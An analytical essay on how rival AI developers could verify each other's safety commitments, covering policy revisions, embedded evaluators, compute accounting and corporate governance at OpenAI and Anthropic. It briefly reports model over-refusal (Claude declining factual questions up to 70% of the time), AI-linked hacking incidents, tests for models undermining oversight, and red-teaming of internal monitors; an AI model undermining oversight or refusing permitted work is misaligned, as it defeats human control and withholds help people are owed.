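Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it had the required safeguards in place. Outsiders cannot tell whether its security would have been good enough. The clauses about competitors in version 3.0 were unlikely to require a delay. OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's by mid-November, so Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead, and it would have struggled to find strong evidence that every serious competitor had catastrophic risk under control.

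A fixed limit at this threshold would have been especially damaging to Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals without such AI. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. The February rewrite removed a promise that conflicted with this plan, whether or not that was its purpose.

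### Rules and discretion

Economists have studied a similar conflict between fixed rules and freedom to adapt. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, describes a government that wants no houses on a flood plain and says it will not pay for dams there. But once the houses are there, protecting them is the government's best choice, so people who foresee this will build. The government would do better with a rule it could not change.

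Investors in AI can reason like those builders. If they expect a company to drop its safety limits when the limits become costly, they may pay for chips that are useful only without those limits. Buying the chips then makes the limits more expensive to keep.

A permanent rule has dangers too. If Anthropic couldn't have changed its 2023 policy, it would still be trying to measure a safety margin that its tests could not reliably detect. It might also have had to assign scarce security staff to a capability that it no longer considered the main danger.

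One compromise is to allow changes but attach a penalty to them. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann shows that a government can do best by appointing an independent central banker whom it can overrule only by accepting a penalty. The government then leaves the banker alone when the temptation to interfere is small, but it can still step in during a crisis.

This works less well for AI because the crisis may be the situation the promise was made for. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company gained 2 by rushing while its rival was careful, or 90 once the reward for cheating reached 100. Suppose the company would lose 5 by rewriting its safety policy, through bad publicity, resignations and arguments with its board. It would keep the policy in the ordinary case and rewrite it when the stakes were highest. Only a penalty above 90 would prevent that, but the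 company would then also keep a mistaken rule that made it lose 80.

### Judging a revision

Rivals cannot avoid this dilemma, but they can tell better revisions from worse ones. A change deserves more trust if the company makes it long before the rule is due to apply, gives others time to respond, and needs the approval of people who would not profit from it. It deserves less if it loosens a limit that is about to constrain the company. The table compares the timing and direction of four changes.

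| Change | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals, April 2025 | 16 months before its first Critical model | Looser, with conditions |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Eight days before it first applied the standard | Looser |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Nearly nine months before it declared its research threshold met | Looser |
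| Anthropic lets its trust approve outside reviewers, April 2026 | Six months before it declared its research threshold met | Tighter |

The change to the insider rule had the worst timing, although it was narrow. The February rewrite is more important and harder to judge. Nine months is a long time in this industry, but two weeks before the rewrite Anthropic had said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two research thresholds, and it could see that the higher one might be next. Anthropic announced the rewrite on the day it took effect, so rivals had no notice. The board's approval is some protection, but directors must also consider the company's commercial interests.

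Companies could make their revisions more credible by letting stricter rules take effect at once and looser ones only after six months. When a company's lead over its rivals lasts weeks, it would gain little in the current race by loosening a rule that would bind it for another half year. The same delay would have to apply to any change to the waiting period itself, or the company could remove the wait first. A mistaken rule would sometimes last six months too long, so the company might need an exception for urgent errors, granted by an outside body. California now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and explain material changes, but Anthropic's policy still lets the company publish a looser version on the day that version takes effect.

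## Checking conduct from inside the companies

Six months' notice of a looser rule would help rivals only if they could tell whether the company was following the old one. The fourth premise of the argument from conduct to trust is that rivals can see the conduct that matters, but much of that conduct takes place before anyone outside the company has used the model.

### What rivals cannot see

Once a developer releases a model, its competitors can pay for access and test it as thoroughly as they like. They cannot see what behavior the company rewarded in training, how its staff used the model in the months before release, which warnings they ignored, or how easily a spy could have copied the weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the failure behind the attack on Hugging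 Face, because that failure arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, and it wanted deeper access, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument.

Publishing everything would be a poor solution because it would show thieves how a company guards its weights and give competitors its training methods. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues looked for other solutions in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They call a claim verifiable if others can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. One of their aims was to let a developer confirm that its competitors follow good practice.

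Anyone who can read a company's records can check the claim "No employee used this model until it had passed these twelve tests," because a single log entry showing earlier use would disprove it, whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague to verify. Brundage and colleagues recommend outside audits, shared reports of accidents, records that let an auditor retrace how a company built a system, and precise measurement of the computing power each project uses.

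### Rivals testing each other's models

Competitors have the expertise to check one another and a strong motive to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards so the other could examine the underlying model. They published the results in August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to undermine human oversight. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated criminals, but VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came out better aligned than Claude. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. On factual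 questions designed to provoke errors, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Each company published some results in which its competitor did better, which a company interested only in advertising would have left out. But the exercise covered only models already on sale. Neither company learned what the other was training next, or whether it would cut its tests short under pressure. Competitors also have good reason to keep unreleased models away from each other. That summer, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the dispute was unrelated to the safety tests.

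### What computing records can show

Rivals can learn something without any access, because large training runs need buildings, electricity and chips that are hard to hide. The amount of computation in a run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A hundred thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A competitor that can estimate the number of chips can therefore work out the largest run the company could have completed.

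Inspectors need a way to find out what a company's chips were doing, since they might have been training a model, serving customers or testing safeguards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, for inspectors to compare with the company's account of its runs. If a secret run used 5% of the chips and inspectors checked 60 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one that was used in it. Even a simple record of which teams used which chips could have largely settled the dispute over OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power.

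But a developer that only counts a rival's chips can miss an acceleration in the rival's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration.

### Outside review on the company's terms

The contract determines how much an outside reviewer can tell the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's agreements with testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and everything an unreleased model produced was confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, whatever they found, though some declined. A favorable report under these terms was weak evidence, because readers could not know whether OpenAI had blocked an unfavorable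 one.

METR obtained wider access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and disclosed how it used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whole companies instead of particular releases, which is closer to what a rival needs. But each company still decided which private information METR could disclose.

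METR has also tested companies' defenses by attacking them. One employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Another worked with someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research for three weeks to test OpenAI's. METR reported new vulnerabilities at both companies.

Even preparing for a review can expose a problem. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found the three hacking incidents that it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the scan missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. The missed transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It counts in Anthropic's favor that it disclosed its own mistake, but it might not have found the incident so soon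 if it had not been preparing material for an outsider.

### The pledge of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would work inside the company, verify that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. This was the first step in a wider plan to pace AI development, and the only one Anthropic promised to take alone. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

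On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. OpenAI named four organizations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
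- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Сизов (2026) gives the details of METR's arrangement with Anthropic in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood with Employee-Level Access"). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the fullest accounts of OpenAI's terms.

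| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams; staff may talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Selected models and records, which vary by assessor; Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees who are not on an approved list |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
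| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo Research; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
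| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and can say publicly if restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially | Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods; Transluce takes no payment |

OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models especially matters to rivals, who cannot test those models themselves. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but competitors will see only the part about released models. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

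Critics responded quickly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots." Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and approved of the organizations chosen, but said that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He was also concerned that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

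OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it had chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims under review. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

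OpenAI's new terms are a clear improvement on the approval it required in 2025, but they still fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI will have kept the promise late if it widens the access next year, but will have reinterpreted it narrowly if it decides the pilot is enough.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published two sets of findings about Anthropic that fall. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on October 20 and concerned Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under older terms that let the company veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing from their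 review. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

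This should reassure a competitor only briefly, because the main reason to think the risk is low would disappear as the models improved.

The findings of November 5 drew on much more information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

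This estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. To explain the gap, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

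METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what it had to leave out. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

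Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, although three weeks earlier it had pledged to redact only in narrow categories. The assessment began a month before Amodei's pledge, which may explain the difference. METR's next assessment of Anthropic will be a better test of the pledge.

Access to Anthropic's private risk report let METR catch something that outsiders could not have seen. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that it was plausible the company had exceeded 2 overall. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would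 have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but hid how close the company was to a doubling.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's declaration five days later that it had met its research threshold was not as early as it seemed.

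### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently.

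OpenAI said that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out," ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter,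 the three denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared OpenAI might use the case to end METR's work or restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI said it had not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not publishing evidence against former employees, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, but the list of approved employees resembles the restrictions the researchers feared. Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining staff may be less candid with evaluators because they do not know what the three did wrong. A written rule on what employees may tell evaluators would help, especially if it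 protected those who followed it.

### Evaluators' ties to the companies

Evaluators can also be too close to the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center where some of those employees also have desks. He writes that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

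METR is more independent of AI developers in its funding than in its social ties. METR says its income comes from donations, although developers give it free access to their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could keep operating if any one company stopped cooperating. Its founder, posting online as elizabethbarnes, has written that METR takes no payment from frontier labs for evaluations but must compete with them for staff. Some of its researchers may therefore expect to work for a lab one day, which would give them a reason not to offend it.

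So far these ties have not kept METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May METR (2026) wrote of an earlier risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey with too few respondents. It followed this with two more critical reviews in the fall, which an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have done.

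Gyges's point about staffing is harder to answer. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer inspection. If six evaluators each read one flagged transcript a minute for eight hours a day, they would need almost 13 working years to finish. So the evaluators have to rely on AI for most of the reading, as Anthropic did.

Embedded evaluators also lack legal authority. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Even legal authority does not guarantee independence. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs and fired her in 2012. She said it fired her because she refused to soften a criticism of Goldman. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit.

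The best evidence on how much an evaluator's incentives matter comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

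In the AI pilots, the companies still choose their evaluators. A worked example shows how much this could matter to a rival. Suppose company A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is careful, and needs 71%, as in the earlier stag hunt. An evaluator finds serious faults in half of careless companies and in a tenth of careful ones. If it reports none at B, A's estimate rises to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.73

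That is just enough. But if A believes the evaluator would keep quiet about half the faults it finds, to avoid losing access, the same report raises the estimate only to

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.66

Some evaluators have larger commercial interests than METR. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture already helped its clients use Claude, so it has business reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic is also an investor in Goodfire, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which would make it useful but hardly an independent check.

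### What a rival learns from a public report

A report that reassures the public may not reassure a competitor. The public mainly wants to know whether a company's models are dangerous. A competitor deciding whether to slow down also needs to know whether the company would do the same, and a review of last summer's models provides little evidence of that.

METR's November assessment could even make a rival less cautious. It gave some evidence of Anthropic's good faith by showing that the company would admit an evaluator who criticized it, but it also suggested that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. A developer that thinks the last round is near has more reason to rush.

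The redactions also affect competitors most. Anthropic withheld evidence because other developers could have used it, but some of them might have needed it to judge how careful Anthropic was. Delay is another problem when leads last only weeks. METR published its view of the July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9.

An evaluator that works at both companies could give each a more useful answer. METR could tell OpenAI whether Anthropic had completed an agreed set of tests before its staff began using a new model, and tell Anthropic the same about OpenAI. A yes or no would reveal very little about how either company trains its models. The exchange could be quick, and either company could make its caution depend on the answer.

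Such an evaluator would hold valuable secrets from both companies. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information within a small group. These restrictions may not prevent accidental leaks. If METR asked OpenAI's researchers about a training method it had seen only at Anthropic, the question could reveal the method. METR also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

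The two companies would also have to agree on what a "yes" meant. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September, it acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report what they find.

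## Corporate structures meant to bind a company to its mission

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given certain people the power, at least on paper, to stop the company from breaking a safety promise. These people are supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its share price. This is a form of self-binding, in which a company arranges its ownership and control to make promises harder for its own leaders to break. An evaluator who learns that a company is about to break a promise can only report it.

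### Hostages and three tests

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson studied how businesses make promises believable by giving hostages, meaning things of value that they lose if they break their word. Suppose a supplier must build a factory that is useful to only one customer. If the customer pays for part of the factory, it will also lose money if it walks away. The best hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, because a holder who valued it might keep it even if the giver behaved well.

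If a company that rushes is certain to lose its hostage, the hostage, like any penalty, must be worth more than the gain from rushing. That gain was 2 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma and 90 when the stakes were highest. If the chance of losing the hostage is only 10%, it must be worth more than 20 in the first case and more than 900 in the second.

In a company with a public mission, the hostage is usually the leaders' control. If they betray the mission, independent directors can fire them. To judge whether this threat is real, a rival can ask three questions:

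- Who can trigger it, and would they know when to?
- Who can remove it?
- Would it survive pressure from investors and staff?

### OpenAI's original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and had a duty to the mission, not to investors. OpenAI also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, even if OpenAI built AGI and became worth trillions.

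The cap was a clever answer to the last-round problem. It left investors with ordinary commercial incentives but took away their share of the most extreme profits, which were the most likely to justify a reckless race. The board could also fire the chief executive without investors' approval, and only the board could change its own membership. On paper, the design did well on the first two tests.

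### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and got almost no warning. It offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, signed the letter too. Within five days Altman was back, and three of those four directors had left the board.

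The directors lost their leverage over Altman because Microsoft could offer him most of the people and technology that made his job valuable. They still controlled the legal entity, but it would have been worth little without its staff.

They had also struggled to find out what was happening inside the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had prepared a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the independent directors. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, an executive who reported to Altman. The board did not publish its evidence at the time, so employees had little reason to take its side.

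The crisis was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous release. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused the crisis, not a concern about product safety. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Employees might have been less united against a board that had shown them a dangerous model. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend in which Anthropic would lead. A board that answered to investors would hardly have considered handing the company to a competitor. The structure did therefore give these directors unusual freedom, although they couldn't keep it.

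### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Investors wanted a simpler company, and a 2025 funding round led by SoftBank would have shrunk from $40 billion to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control, but ten days later its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still called the petition's view of its charitable focus a serious misconception. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes OpenAI's reversal on nonprofit control to prompting by the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

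Under the final arrangement, completed in October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. Investors received ordinary shares without a cap on their profits. The nonprofit kept control and held about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%.

The two attorneys general did not object, but they obtained conditions. According to the Delaware announcement and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these include the following:

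- The nonprofit alone appoints the business's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board but can observe its meetings.
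- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the business's control or mission, or gives up its right to appoint directors.

The second condition is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation because it bars directors from weighing profit at all. Directors could still approve a hurried release by arguing that the mission would suffer if a less careful company released first.

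Delaware also requires the business to follow the principles in OpenAI's Charter, so the Charter's 2018 promise to step aside for a rival project has somewhat more legal support than one would infer from OpenAI's newer statements of principle. A rival still could not enforce the promise, and an attorney general would have to decide what the vague condition that triggers it means.

The conditions improve on the 2023 board in some ways. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, receives the same safety information as the business's directors. This helps only if managers inform the directors, but the committee will also get Transluce's complete findings, regardless of what managers pass on. The committee's record is hard to judge because in November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its work.

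OpenAI cannot remove these conditions as easily as it can rewrite a safety framework. The agreement with California ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. But the nonprofit's control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up. The 21-day notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto.

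Two features weaken the board's independence. The conditions require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the business's board, so most of them can sit on the board they oversee. The nonprofit is also a large shareholder, so a delay that hurt OpenAI's share price would shrink its charitable budget. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to impose its judgment in 2023, but it was defeated, which on balance supports his conclusion.

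OpenAI's staff could probably threaten to leave again. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until a panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first. Under those terms, employees who moved to Microsoft could have continued much of their work.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises himself, accusing its leaders of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case that June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring before trial. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) described the verdict as the end of the legal battle.

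The case made public the founders' emails and Sutskever's testimony, which OpenAI would probably not have released on its own. It failed as a means of enforcement, even though few future donors will be in a better position than Musk, who had given tens of millions of dollars, kept records of what the founders told him and could afford years of litigation.

The attorneys general can still act, because the verdict does not bind them and California explicitly reserved its rights. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". That includes OpenAI's competitors, but they cannot make the attorney general bring a case.

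### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its early days. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust holds special Class T stock, which lets it elect a growing number of directors. It now chooses four of the seven directors.

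Anthropic's structure separates overseers from managers more clearly than OpenAI's does. The trustees are not directors, and they appoint their own successors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must give a committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of new appointments. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee.

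A trust can have the right to choose most of a company's directors without having done so. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he would have decided if the two groups had disagreed over a release. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

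It is harder to find out who can remove the trust's power. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. The blogger loops found no such override in the September 2026 charter and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Mowshowitz read the company's later share-sale filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

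Outsiders also disagree about what the trust can do. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* ("Who Really Has a Say at Anthropic Before Its Share Sale") (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if Anthropic needs the trust's consent only on particular questions, such as the risk reports that require its approval under the company's safety policy. The board could remove that requirement after consulting the trust, so this approval power is much less secure than the trust's power to choose directors.

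### What the November listing changed

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares, and it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. Its *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, which separate wealth from control.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among them | Yes |
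| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |

The Class F share was the main change. People familiar with the plan said it was meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The founders can now choose all three directors whom the trust does not, including one whom preferred shareholders used to elect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three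 founders for 90 days. After that, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* This would slow anyone who bought up the company's stock to change its direction.

Ordinary investors therefore have little formal power. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock but have no general voting rights. On this part of the third test, Anthropic does better than OpenAI did in 2023.

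But the Class F share frees the founders from investors without binding them to anything. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta, and people don't take that as a promise of caution. If Anthropic's founders wanted to slow down or speed up, shareholders could not outvote them. The trust is the only body above the founders that could resist them, through the directors it chooses.

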